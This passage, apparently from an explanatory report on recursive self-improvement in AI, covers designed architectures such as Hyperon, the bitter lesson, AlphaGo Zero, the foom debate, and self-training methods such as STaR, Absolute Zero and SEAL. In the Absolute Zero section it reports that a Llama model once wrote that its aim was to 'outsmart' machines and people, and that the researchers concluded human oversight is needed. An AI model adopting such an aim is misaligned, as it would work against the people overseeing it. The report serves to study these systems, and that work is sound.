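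This only works if the algorithms fit together, which Goertzel acknowledges is hard. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, he writes that every component needs a lot of adjustment before it works at a practical scale. If developers combine dozens of components blindly and try to adjust them all at once, the task becomes "an intractable global optimization problem". Yudkowsky's interdependent modules had the same difficulty.

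In Hyperon, the algorithms themselves consist of Atoms. Developers write them in MeTTa (Meta Type Talk), which *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) describes as a language for both developers and Hyperon's own algorithms. A MeTTa program searches the Atomspace for structures that match a pattern. The Atomspace can also contain MeTTa programs, so one program can find and change another.

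For example, the Atomspace might contain a rule for doubling a number by multiplying it by two. A second program could search for rules of that form and replace this one with a rule that adds the number to itself. Any request to double a number would then use the new rule. In principle, the second program could also be changed this way, including any part that selects the changes.

MeTTa makes a change like this easy to make, but doesn't ensure that it's useful. EURISKO's changes were also easy to make, and at first they seldom helped. Hyperon would need a way to find good changes and to protect its acceptance test from the programs being tested.

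### What Hyperon's developers had built by late 2026

In 2023, Goertzel and colleagues described self-modification and improvement of Hyperon's code as future possibilities. By 2026 the project had produced an agent called OmegaClaw. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel calls it the project's first result that an average person can chat with in a simple way. The developers took the basic design of OpenClaw, an agent program built around a language model, and rewrote it in MeTTa, using the Atomspace for working and long-term memory.

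OmegaClaw shows that an agent can run on Hyperon's language and knowledge store. Goertzel calls it self-modifying, but his main evidence in that post is a conversation about honesty and self-deception, which can't show that the agent's changes to itself make it more capable.

In 2026, Hyperon's developers were still planning a systematic attempt at self-improvement. The day after that year's AGI-26 conference, some of the team met in San Francisco to discuss a "governed, guided" loop. It would start with a group of OmegaClaw agents and evaluate them on a range of measures, and the developers would then make changes in small, monitored steps. This would give Hyperon an acceptance test, but demonstrating recursive self-improvement would also require the comparison of old and revised improvers that Han and colleagues proposed. In a 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build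 AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel gave 2029 as his date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities at the human level.

### The case for explicit design

Advocates of explicit design argue that a system can improve itself deliberately only if it can inspect itself. Nivel and colleagues wanted to give AERA "an ability to analyze and rewrite its own structure". A model in AERA or a rule in Hyperon has a definite place and a readable form, so the system can trace a failure to that model or rule and change it. A neural network spreads its knowledge over many weights, none of which normally corresponds to a single fact or skill.

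They also value parts that a system can recombine. Nivel and colleagues argued that small, abstract models are "more likely to be useful for implementing several higher-level functions" than large ones. For example, every plan that involves picking something up can use the same model of how to grasp an object. Goertzel and colleagues thought human-level intelligence had so many interdependent aspects that it would "defy achievement via simplistic cognitive architectures", among which they included language models.

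Their other main argument is that learning should continue while a system works. In AERA, learning is "always on", and NARS and Soar can also use what they have just learned in the next task. A frozen language model can't do this without a scaffold that stores what it learns.

Goertzel adds in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that simply enlarging transformers, the networks behind most language models, now brings smaller returns. He estimates that ten times as much training computation brings roughly a twofold improvement on benchmarks, and says the gains are not in the kinds of generalisation that matter for AGI.

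The main criticism of these architectures is that they have few results on benchmarks that other systems also take, so it is hard to tell whether their extra structure helps. Some of their own benchmarks can't be used to tell either. For example, *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) translates reasoning problems into Narsese, the formal language of NARS, runs each translation in a version of NARS, and keeps only the problems that it answers correctly. This is a sensible check on the translations, but it leaves only problems that NARS can already solve. The benchmark can therefore measure how well another program translates into Narsese, but not whether NARS reasons better than other systems.

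Advocates reply that benchmarks often reward narrow skills. Goertzel recalls realising as a teenager that quite simple algorithms could do tasks that seem to require general intelligence in people. Nivel and colleagues complained in 2013 that learning systems typically handled one predefined task in an unchanging environment. There are practical reasons too. Goertzel and colleagues say that OpenCog began when computers and data were too limited for rapid experiments, so progress came mainly from theory. *DriftScript* attributes some of NARS's limited adoption to Narsese, which is hard for anyone outside a small group of specialists to read and write.

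The reply about narrow skills was more convincing when most benchmarks tested fixed skills. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in unfamiliar interactive environments without natural-language instructions, so it has to work out the goals and rules. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version in September 2026, and 99.9% with a scaffold that preserved its reasoning between requests. The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, reports both scores in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The scores are evidence against his claim that the latest gains don't involve the relevant kinds of generalisation, though they don't show that a model can keep what it learns for later tasks. ARC-AGI-3 requires no knowledge of language, so it would also be a reasonable test for a designed architecture, but there seem to be no published scores for Soar, NARS, AERA or Hyperon.

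## Why did learned systems overtake designed architectures?

The best-known explanation starts from the falling price of computing. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, who helped develop reinforcement learning, argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that take advantage of more computing have eventually beaten methods that rely on what people know about a problem.

### Cheaper computing and built-in knowledge

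The computing that a team can afford hardly changes during a typical research project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to add knowledge, such as a rule that good chess players follow. Sutton accepts that this always helps at first. But if the price of computing halves every 18 months, the same money buys four times as much after three years and about 100 times as much after ten. Search and learning can use almost any amount of computing, search by examining more possibilities and learning by adjusting a system to more examples. Programs full of human knowledge tend to be too complicated to benefit as much, so their progress levels off.

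Sutton's first two cases are chess and Go. Most chess researchers tried to program in a human understanding of the game, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching very deeply on special hardware. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. Researchers first used their knowledge of Go to avoid searching, and had far more success once they combined large-scale search with programs that learned by playing against themselves.

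In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of unobserved states and estimate how likely each state is to produce a given sound. The hidden Markov models won, and neural networks later did better with even less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, researchers used to write programs that searched images for edges or simple solid shapes. Networks trained on images have replaced those programs.

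The chess example supports only part of this argument. Sutton himself says that learning played little part in Deep Blue. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, classes it as an expert system, a program built on rules and logic. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, but it also drew on 700,000 grandmaster games and a store of solved endings. Its victory shows the value of search on fast hardware, while the argument for learning depends on Go, speech and vision.

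Sutton also chose his cases with hindsight. The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* cites two later studies that fit his argument. One examined 20 years of papers from a leading computer-vision conference and found that they followed his principles closely, which shows what researchers adopted but not why it worked. The other tested the argument more directly and found that, across a variety of environments, general methods for stabilising a network's training significantly outperformed improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning.

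Learned systems may instead have won because they received most of the money and computing. Nobody has given a cognitive architecture the resources of a leading language model, so this explanation remains possible. But designed programs often made poor use of extra computing. AM was producing mostly junk by the end of an hour-long run, and five new rules made Soar four times slower on the magic square. More hardware would have let both programs do more work, but it wouldn't have fixed either problem.

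### How training uses the extra computing

Neural networks have an advantage here because a small change to a weight usually causes a small change in the output. An algorithm can therefore calculate which direction to move each weight in. The basic rule is:

new w = w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here w is a weight, E is the network's error, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The term ∂E/∂w is the slope, which is how fast the error rises as the weight rises. If raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.002, the slope is 0.2. With η set to 0.1, the algorithm lowers the weight by 0.02.

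Backpropagation calculates these slopes for the whole network, starting with the error at the output and using the slopes in each layer to calculate those in the layer before. To get the same information by trial and error, a programmer would have to change each weight separately and measure the result, which would take a million trials for a network with a million weights. EURISKO could test an altered rule, but it had no way to work out from a failed test how to alter every other part of the rule.

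Researchers took a long time to find backpropagation. The perceptron, a simple network from 1957, had a single layer of adjustable weights and couldn't learn to output 1 only when exactly one of two inputs was 1. A network with more layers can do this if its units respond nonlinearly, but before backpropagation, researchers didn't know how to train one. In a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky counted 17 years from the perceptron to backpropagation and thought it should have taken a few days at most.

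Computing power alone therefore doesn't explain why networks won. Researchers also needed a training method that could use it, and for decades after they found one, they lacked the computing power and data to get impressive results. Once they had all three, plain training was hard to beat. The 2023 post *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* lists many attempts to improve on it, including evolving better network layouts, copying how biological neurons learn, and building learned optimisers into the network, and concludes that most don't work very well. The list also includes models that rewrite their own training data, a method that has since become more useful.

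### What people still design

One objection to Sutton is that learned systems contain a lot of design. People invented convolution, attention and tree search, and all three reflect ideas about how to solve problems.

Convolution applies the same small pattern detector across a whole image or board. Connecting each of a Go board's 361 points to each of 361 units in the next layer would take 130,321 weights, while a detector that covers 3 × 3 points needs nine. The saving depends on the designers' assumption that a useful pattern can appear anywhere. Attention, the central operation in a transformer, calculates how much each word in a text should draw on the others. Tree search explores possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those.

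Sutton's essay allows for some built-in structure. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution and some assumptions about what stays the same when an image changes. He wants researchers to build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", and to leave out what those methods would find. Convolution and attention, for example, have no built-in knowledge of faces or grammar, so the network has to learn these.

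That answers the objection, but it makes the lesson less precise, because someone could call a structure a meta-method after it succeeds or built-in knowledge after it fails. It is fairer to ask in advance whether the structure will still help when the system has 100 times as much computing power.

Generality isn't enough either. Soar's chunking is also a general method, but it mostly stores conclusions that Soar has already reached using its existing rules. More computing power doesn't supply the knowledge those rules lack, whereas a network can learn new regularities from more data.

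### AlphaGo Zero as a worked case

DeepMind's Go programs show how far this removal of built-in knowledge went. AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, was stronger despite its simpler design. Yudkowsky (2017) writes in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that it passed human level after three days of playing against itself.

| | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) |
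|---|---|---|
| Human games used in training | About 160,000 | None |
| Features of Go chosen by people | Some | None |
| Networks | One to suggest moves and one to judge positions | One that does both |
| How it judges a position during search | A network, plus random play to the end of the game | The network alone |

AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The tree search uses these numbers to decide which lines of play to explore. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The search explores both, finds that A leads to bad positions, and then mostly explores B. Training then raises the probability the network gives B in that position. When the game ends, training also moves the network's estimates of who was winning towards the actual result. The next search uses the improved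 network, and the moves it chooses are used to improve the network again.

People designed the search, the network's layout and the training procedure. They also gave the program the rules of Go, so it could simulate any sequence of moves perfectly and always tell who had won. Training produced everything else, including opening sequences that players had spent centuries developing.

EURISKO had no reliable way to tell whether a new rule was good, while AlphaGo Zero had an exact acceptance test that took almost no computation to run. Few problems besides Go come with both known rules and such a test. AlphaGo Zero is therefore strong evidence that a simple design can replace human knowledge in a game like Go, but weaker evidence about work where the rules are unknown or success is hard to judge.

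### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

AlphaGo Zero revived a 2008 argument between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. MIRI published the argument as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden, local rise in AI ability.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether intelligence comes mostly from a good architecture or from a large amount of accumulated content, such as knowledge and specialised tools. Yudkowsky argued that humans far surpass chimpanzees because their brains are better designed. Hanson thought that this design had brought a one-time gain by allowing people to accumulate culture. They also disagreed about whether a single project could pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected many companies to build components and sell them to each other, which would spread progress widely.

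Neither question is about neural networks. Either a seed AI made of designed modules or a large trained network would support Yudkowsky's view if one team could build it and it quickly became capable of almost everything. Hanson's specialised components could also be either designed or trained.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero supported his position on both questions. It used no human knowledge of Go and played better as a result. One laboratory built it without a market of specialist suppliers, and in about two years Go programs went from losing to professionals to far surpassing them. He wrote that "reality held a more extreme position than I did", since this happened without self-improvement, which he had expected to be the main cause of such rapid gains.

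Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Computer scientists already had others, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting a line to data, each superhuman at its own job. In his view, most software still needs complicated combinations of such tools, and AI that could do most of the world's work would need many more. He thought that finding one more tool was little evidence about how many were required, and that the best evidence would come from seeing how complex a strong, broad system turned out to be.

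Language models are a better test by that standard, because they are much broader than a Go program. They count against Hanson's expectation of complex designs, since the same basic network can translate, write code and answer medical questions. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. That writing is accumulated content in Hanson's sense, although no specialists had to turn it into components. On the second question, several companies have built models of similar ability, using many of the same published methods. So far that is closer to what Hanson expected than to one project overtaking the world.

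### How Yudkowsky changed his mind about networks

In 2002, Yudkowsky considered neural networks useful tools, not complete minds. In the 2008 post, he objected to people who presented networks as a revolution against logic. He wrote that networks had also failed to produce real AI for 30 years, but that this alone didn't justify any conclusion. When a reader criticised networks in the comments, he replied, "I'm no fan of neurons".

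He didn't favour the traditional alternative either, and said in the same post that old-fashioned symbolic programs would not produce general intelligence "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon". He thought the choice between logic and networks left out most possible designs. One of his examples was a Bayesian network, which represents how events affect each other's probabilities and can either learn those relationships or have them programmed in. Another was a running robot whose builders completely understood its controller, which had about 20 artificial neurons, each with its own equation.

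Yudkowsky later conceded some ground on how much design was necessary. In a discussion with Ngo in late 2021, he granted that the language model GPT-3 was some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who had expected large gains from making networks bigger. That same year, he wrote that it had been "very unpleasantly surprising" how little architectural complexity a system needed to begin generalising. He could now imagine developers scaling a system past human level without recursive self-improvement. This also made it more plausible to him that AI might stay at such a level for a while before any sudden takeoff.

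In a 2023 talk, he guessed that AI smarter than humanity would need "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". He still objected that nobody understands what happens inside these networks. He had changed his mind about what the networks could do, but that didn't resolve his concern about whether people could make them safe.

### Whether the argument needed a seed AI

Soares and Bensinger (2022), in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, say the original argument for recursive self-improvement never depended on seed AI, so it still applies if networks can reach high ability without rewriting themselves. Both worked at MIRI, and they say its staff emphasised self-improvement around 2008 because many people then believed that AI could not far exceed human ability, or that progress would continue at its usual pace even after AI was used in the research. Self-improvement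 was a reason to reject both beliefs, whatever kind of system came first.

They concede that seed AI was Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning took off. In 2003 no approach to AI worked well, so it seemed likely that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, and that they could then build something small and clean that improved itself. They also accept that MIRI was slow to recognise how far deep learning might go. In January 2015, Soares put the chance that deep learning would lead all the way to AGI at 10–40%.

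A reader replied to Soares and Bensinger that this account leaves out MIRI's own plans. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, intended to build a seed AI and said so on its website in about 2006. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky jokingly called it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". The institute therefore used self-improvement in its plan for building AI as well as in its reply to sceptics.

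The reader is right about the history, and the 2002 paper supports that account. But Soares and Bensinger are right that the general argument can hold without that plan. Good's version required only machines that are better than people at designing machines, and a neural network could meet that condition by improving the code and data used to train its successor.

The more serious difficulty is speed. A seed AI could rewrite a routine and run the new version at once, but a network that designs a better successor has to wait for a long and expensive training run. Fine-tuning or editing a scaffold is faster but may bring smaller gains. Evidence that AI can exceed human ability doesn't show how quickly it could improve itself.

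### The case against networks in 2026

Some researchers still think neural networks lack something essential. In *Logical vs. Analogical* (1991), Marvin Minsky argued that purely numerical networks can't reason well and that purely logical systems have other failings. He thought AI needed several ways to represent knowledge. He also explained that hand-written rules disappoint because a rule can look general in a small, simple domain but has more and more exceptions as the domain grows. This is another reason for the results Sutton describes.

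Sublime's objections are more recent. He expects AGI to adapt to unfamiliar tasks, reason with common sense and remember earlier problems and their solutions, and he doubts that current networks are a good basis for this. His examples include AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. At first, it could play only one of the game's three races, on maps it had trained on, whereas a human beginner can switch races and still play, though perhaps badly. In some matches, AlphaStar also wrongly estimated whether it was winning and began to behave erratically.

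AlphaStar did have these faults, but they are poor evidence about the best models of 2026, since GPT-6 Astra did well in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3. The objection about memory is stronger, because Astra did much better when its scaffold preserved its earlier reasoning, a kind of memory that its weights alone didn't provide.

Yann LeCun, who developed early convolutional networks, makes a different criticism. He rejects language models as a route to human-level intelligence, because he thinks that learning to predict text gives a system too weak a grasp of the physical world and too little ability to plan. In 2022 he proposed an architecture with six modules:

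- a perception module estimates the current state of the world;
- a world model predicts what different actions would lead to;
- a cost module scores those predictions;
- an actor searches for the actions with the lowest cost;
- a short-term memory stores states and their costs;
- a configurator adjusts the other modules for the task.

To pick up a cup, for example, such a system would generate several possible movements, predict the result of each, and choose one predicted to end with the cup in its hand. The world model would learn mainly from observation, such as video. It would predict an abstract summary of what comes next and ignore details that can't be predicted, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

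ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against a broad form of LeCun's criticism, since a model worked out how unfamiliar environments respond to its actions. It doesn't test the handling of real objects, so his claim about the physical world remains largely open. In his alternative, LeCun specifies the modules and how they connect, as the designers of cognitive architectures did, but nearly all the modules are neural networks that learn their contents instead of having them written by hand. The main exception is the part of the cost module that defines the system's basic drives, which he would fix permanently, much as AERA's designers did.

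## How does a learned system improve from its own output?

AlphaGo Zero could improve by training on its own games because the rules of Go determine who won each one. A language model can also train on its own output if there is a way to check it. The model attempts a set of problems, an automatic check removes the failed attempts, and training on the rest produces a better model, which then attempts the problems again.

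### Keeping the reasoning that reaches the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used this loop to teach a language model to reason step by step. People had written few examples of such reasoning, but large sets of questions with known answers already existed. The model was GPT-J, which has six billion weights. Each round had four steps:

1. GPT-J read ten questions with worked reasoning, then wrote its own reasoning and answer for every question in the training set.
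2. A program compared these answers with the known ones and kept the reasoning that had led to a correct answer.
3. Fine-tuning trained a fresh copy of the original GPT-J on that reasoning.
4. The fine-tuned model began the next round.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, GPT-J answered 36.6% of the questions correctly when given the worked examples. Training it on the correct answers, without any reasoning, raised this to 60.0%. Training it with the STaR loop instead raised it to 68.8%.

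The loop stopped improving once the model could solve no new training questions, because failed attempts contributed nothing. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave GPT-J the correct answer as a hint when it failed a question, and had it write reasoning that led to that answer. They then removed the hint and trained the model as if it had found the reasoning unaided. This raised the score to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger. Hints helped much less on school maths problems, where the loop raised the score from 3.1% to 10.1% without them and to 10.7% with them.

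### Why a check can teach a model anything

The model writes all the reasoning it trains on, so the new information comes from the check. The check is useful because checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. For example, a person might have to try several numbers to find a whole number x for which x³ − x = 1,320, but could confirm that 11 works with one short calculation.

A model can learn from problems it usually gets wrong, because repeated attempts may include a correct one. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

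| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 0 |

With enough attempts, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will probably produce a correct solution for the training set. If training on that solution raises the success rate to 30%, the model is almost certain to produce another in the next round. If the model has no chance of solving a problem, it will never produce a solution to train on, however many attempts it makes. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the starting model can't produce any correct answers. Zelikman and colleagues ran into a practical version of this limit with GPT-2, an older and smaller model that couldn't start the loop even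 on arithmetic.

But a problem that a model can't solve in one round may become solvable after the model trains on other problems. Before training, GPT-J got under 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. Without hints, it learned sums of each length only after it had become good at sums one digit shorter. With hints, it reached 89.5% on sums of up to five digits after 16 rounds. When Zelikman and colleagues later added longer sums to its training, it also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, lengths it had never trained on.

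The loop also depends on how accurate the check is. Suppose 10 of every 100 attempts at a five-option question reason soundly and reach the right answer, while the other 90 end in a random guess. About 18 guesses will be right by luck, so about 28 attempts pass, nearly two-thirds of them with bad reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they made GPT-J's output more random to get more correct answers. More answers were right despite faulty reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. In arithmetic, the models' written working became meaningless.

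Some systems have no known answers to check against and use the model to judge its own output. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model's current judgement limits how far such a system can improve.

### Absolute Zero sets its own problems

STaR needed people to supply the questions and answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, replaced both with a Python interpreter, the software that runs programs written in the Python language. Their model writes a short program and an input for it, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out one of the three parts from the others:

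- the output, given the program and the input;
- an input that would produce the given output;
- the program, given a description and some examples of inputs and outputs.

For example, a program might return the second-largest number in a list. If the output is 7, the model has to find a list whose second-largest number is 7. Many lists would work, so the interpreter runs the program on the model's list and accepts it if the result is 7. When the model has to write the program, the interpreter also tests it on examples that the model hasn't seen.

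Before the model attempts each task, the interpreter runs the task's program twice and rejects it if it crashes or gives different outputs. A filter also blocks programs that use certain risky software packages. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

Training rewards the model for solving tasks and also for setting useful ones. If s is the share of attempts that solve a task, the reward for setting it is:

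reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

A task the model solves in two of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.75, and one it solves in six of eight earns 0.25. Impossible tasks earn nothing. As the model improves, old tasks become too easy to earn much, so it has to set harder ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on maths and coding problems written by people. The average score of a model with seven billion weights, already specialised in code, rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, trained on 57,000 human-selected problems. A smaller version gained 5.7 points and a larger one 13.2. But on maths alone, several models trained on human-selected maths problems did better. With a Llama model as the starting point, the average rose by 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for a method that used human-selected problems. Self-set problems can therefore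 replace human ones in this kind of training, but they aren't always better. The starting models had already learned from a great deal of human writing during pre-training.

Absolute Zero revises part of its own improver, because training changes how the model sets tasks. To measure the effect of training in task-setting, Zhao and colleagues trained another model only to solve tasks and prompted it to set them. Its average score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full system, so training in task-setting supplied about a fifth of the total gain. The comparison is useful, but it comes from a single model, and training on solving still changed the weights that the second model used to set tasks.

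People chose the interpreter, the reward formulas and the training algorithm, which stayed fixed. The interpreter reliably checks answers but not the reasoning behind them. During an ordinary coding task, the Llama version once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart" groups of machines and people. Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need human oversight.

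### SEAL writes its own training data

Zweiger and colleagues built SEAL, a system that generates study material instead of solutions. One of its tasks is to learn the facts in a passage so that it can later answer questions without rereading it. Fine-tuning on the passage alone barely helps, so SEAL writes a list of statements that follow from the passage and trains on those too. For example, if a passage gives an architect's date of birth and the year a bridge opened, one statement might give the architect's age when it opened.

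SEAL has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model writes several sets of statements about a passage. Fine-tuning on each set produces a separate updated copy, which then answers questions about the passage. The outer loop trains the original model to write more sets like the one that led to the best answers, so it selects material by how much a model learns from it rather than by how good it looks.

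Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on a model with seven billion weights. The figures are the percentage of questions it answered correctly without the passage:

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before outer training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
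| Passage and the model's own statements, after outer training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The outer loop trained the model to write better training data, and so changed the improver. The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% is close to the comparison Han and colleagues proposed between an old improver and a revised one, but the outer loop also changed the weights of the model that had to learn from the data. After two rounds of outer training, the model's own data gave better results than GPT-4.1's statements, and further rounds brought smaller gains.

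In a second experiment, SEAL generated the settings for training a very small model on visual puzzles from ARC, an earlier benchmark in the same series as ARC-AGI-3. The settings specified whether to add rotated or reflected copies of the examples, and how fast and how long to train. The success rate rose from 20% before outer training to 72.5% after it, while settings designed by people reached 100%. The test had only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

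SEAL controls what goes into fine-tuning, but *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that its update step is fixed. The paper describes a wider range of possible "self-edits", including arbitrary code that alters the weights or the scaffold. SEAL also needs questions and answers for every passage it learns from during outer training. Each candidate takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate because the system has to fine-tune and test a model, whereas STaR only had to compare two answers.

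### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers now usually run the loop as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check. This clearly raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to settle this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of what the model can do at all.

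The two measures can move in opposite directions. Take a test with just two problems, and suppose that training concentrates on the easier one:

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | Over 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more accurate on a single attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

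Yue and colleagues found this pattern on tests of maths, coding and reasoning about images. They compared models of up to 32 billion weights with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the starting models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the largest starting model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

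Lucky guesses might explain some of this, since a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models solved. On one school maths benchmark, the starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model had valid solutions for 23 of its 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

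Yue and colleagues also examined whether reinforcement learning had given the model new methods. The starting model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could already have written them. This test used only two problems, so it is weaker evidence than the pass@k results. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from a stronger model outperformed its starting model at every value of k. They concluded that learning from a stronger model can extend a model's abilities, while reinforcement learning as practised then had not. They left open whether much more training or better ways to explore would change this.

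Some of the same researchers published *Absolute Zero* a month later. It reports results from a single attempt per problem, so its gains could also come from abilities the starting models already had.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) objects that a model can gain new abilities even when the total number of problems it can solve falls. It tracked individual problems during training and found that the model became able to solve some that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Other problems stopped being solvable, and these losses increasingly offset the gains as training went on. The paper then restricted training to problems with a particular success rate. Updates from problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on both benchmarks, while updates from easier problems could lower it. This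 doesn't contradict the rule about problems with no chance of success, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) cites another reply, from Liu and colleagues, that prolonged reinforcement learning does extend what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its starting model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* suggests a way to reconcile the findings. Training mainly makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

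That seems the best reading of the evidence, and it makes the choice of problems important. The results of Yue and colleagues show how standard training affected the models they tested, but they don't establish a limit on every form of reinforcement learning. In self-improvement, making a model more reliable can also extend its abilities. A model that needs 1,000 attempts to solve a problem can't use that solution as a step in a longer one. If training raises its success rate to 50%, it can, and it can start to solve longer problems, as GPT-J did when it learned to add. But a loop that loses rare solutions has less to build on in later rounds, even while its accuracy is rising.

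### What a model loses by training on itself

The losses are worse when a model trains on its own unchecked output. Its errors enter the next round's training data, and rare but valid material gradually disappears. Researchers call this model collapse.

Some of the decline would happen even if the model made no errors, because each round uses a limited sample. Suppose 1% of the sentences in a text contain a certain rare word, and a model reproduces that proportion exactly. If the next model trains on 100 of its sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word. A model trained only on those sentences would never produce the word, so the word couldn't reappear in later rounds. Common words would survive much longer. A larger sample slows the loss but doesn't stop it.

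Fresh data can bring the word back. If 50 of the 100 sentences in each round came from the original text, there would be a 39% chance per round that at least one of those 50 contained the word.

STaR had two safeguards of this kind. It trained a fresh copy of the original model each round, so changes to the weights didn't build up across rounds, and it usually kept showing the model the ten worked examples. Without those examples after the first round, the model's reasoning drifted further from its original style. SEAL's results also suggest that new material matters. Training the model on its own statements helped even before the outer loop had selected for anything, probably because each set of statements drew on a passage that the model couldn't reliably recall.

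To improve a model, new data has to contain something the model still lacks. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* reports that when robots collect their own practice data, the gains are often modest and level off, and performance sometimes gets worse. A robot might record more of the grasps it already makes well. A sensor may also register a failed grasp as a success, and training then reinforces the mistake.

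Filtering out wrong answers does not prevent a loss of variety. Even when a check accepts every correct solution, common solutions pass most often and rare ones can disappear, which is one explanation for the fall in pass@256. Absolute Zero counters this by showing the model some of its earlier tasks and asking for different ones. Without those examples, its average maths score fell from 38.4 to 33.1.

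Updates can also make a model worse at what it learned earlier. When Zweiger and colleagues had SEAL learn one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined. SEAL's acceptance test covered only the current passage, so nothing in training discouraged this decline. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising updates that lower performance on earlier tasks.

### Changing the way a system learns

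In STaR, Absolute Zero and SEAL, a fixed algorithm still calculates every change to the weights. Researchers have tried several ways to have a learned system do part of this calculation.

Zweiger and colleagues mention self-referential networks, which Schmidhuber proposed and Irie and colleagues later developed. In a self-referential weight matrix, the network's output includes instructions for changing its own weights. For example, the network might output a target of 1 and a rate of 0.5 for a weight that is now 0.4. The weight then moves halfway to the target, to 0.7. Since the same weights also produce the next target and rate, each change can affect how the network makes later ones.

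A learned optimiser is a small network that replaces the fixed formula used to update weights in ordinary training. It takes the gradients as input and outputs how far to move each weight. The optimiser has weights of its own, which people usually train with the fixed formula. A group of learned optimisers can instead train one another. They all start with random weights and perform badly, but a selection rule copies those that do slightly better, and the copies then help to train the rest.

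In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) present SelfWrite, a system that gives a language model tools for inspecting its own network and has it write a program that constructs an edit to its weights. None of the tools calculates gradients, and the process involves no training.

| System | What produces the weight change | What stays fixed | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|
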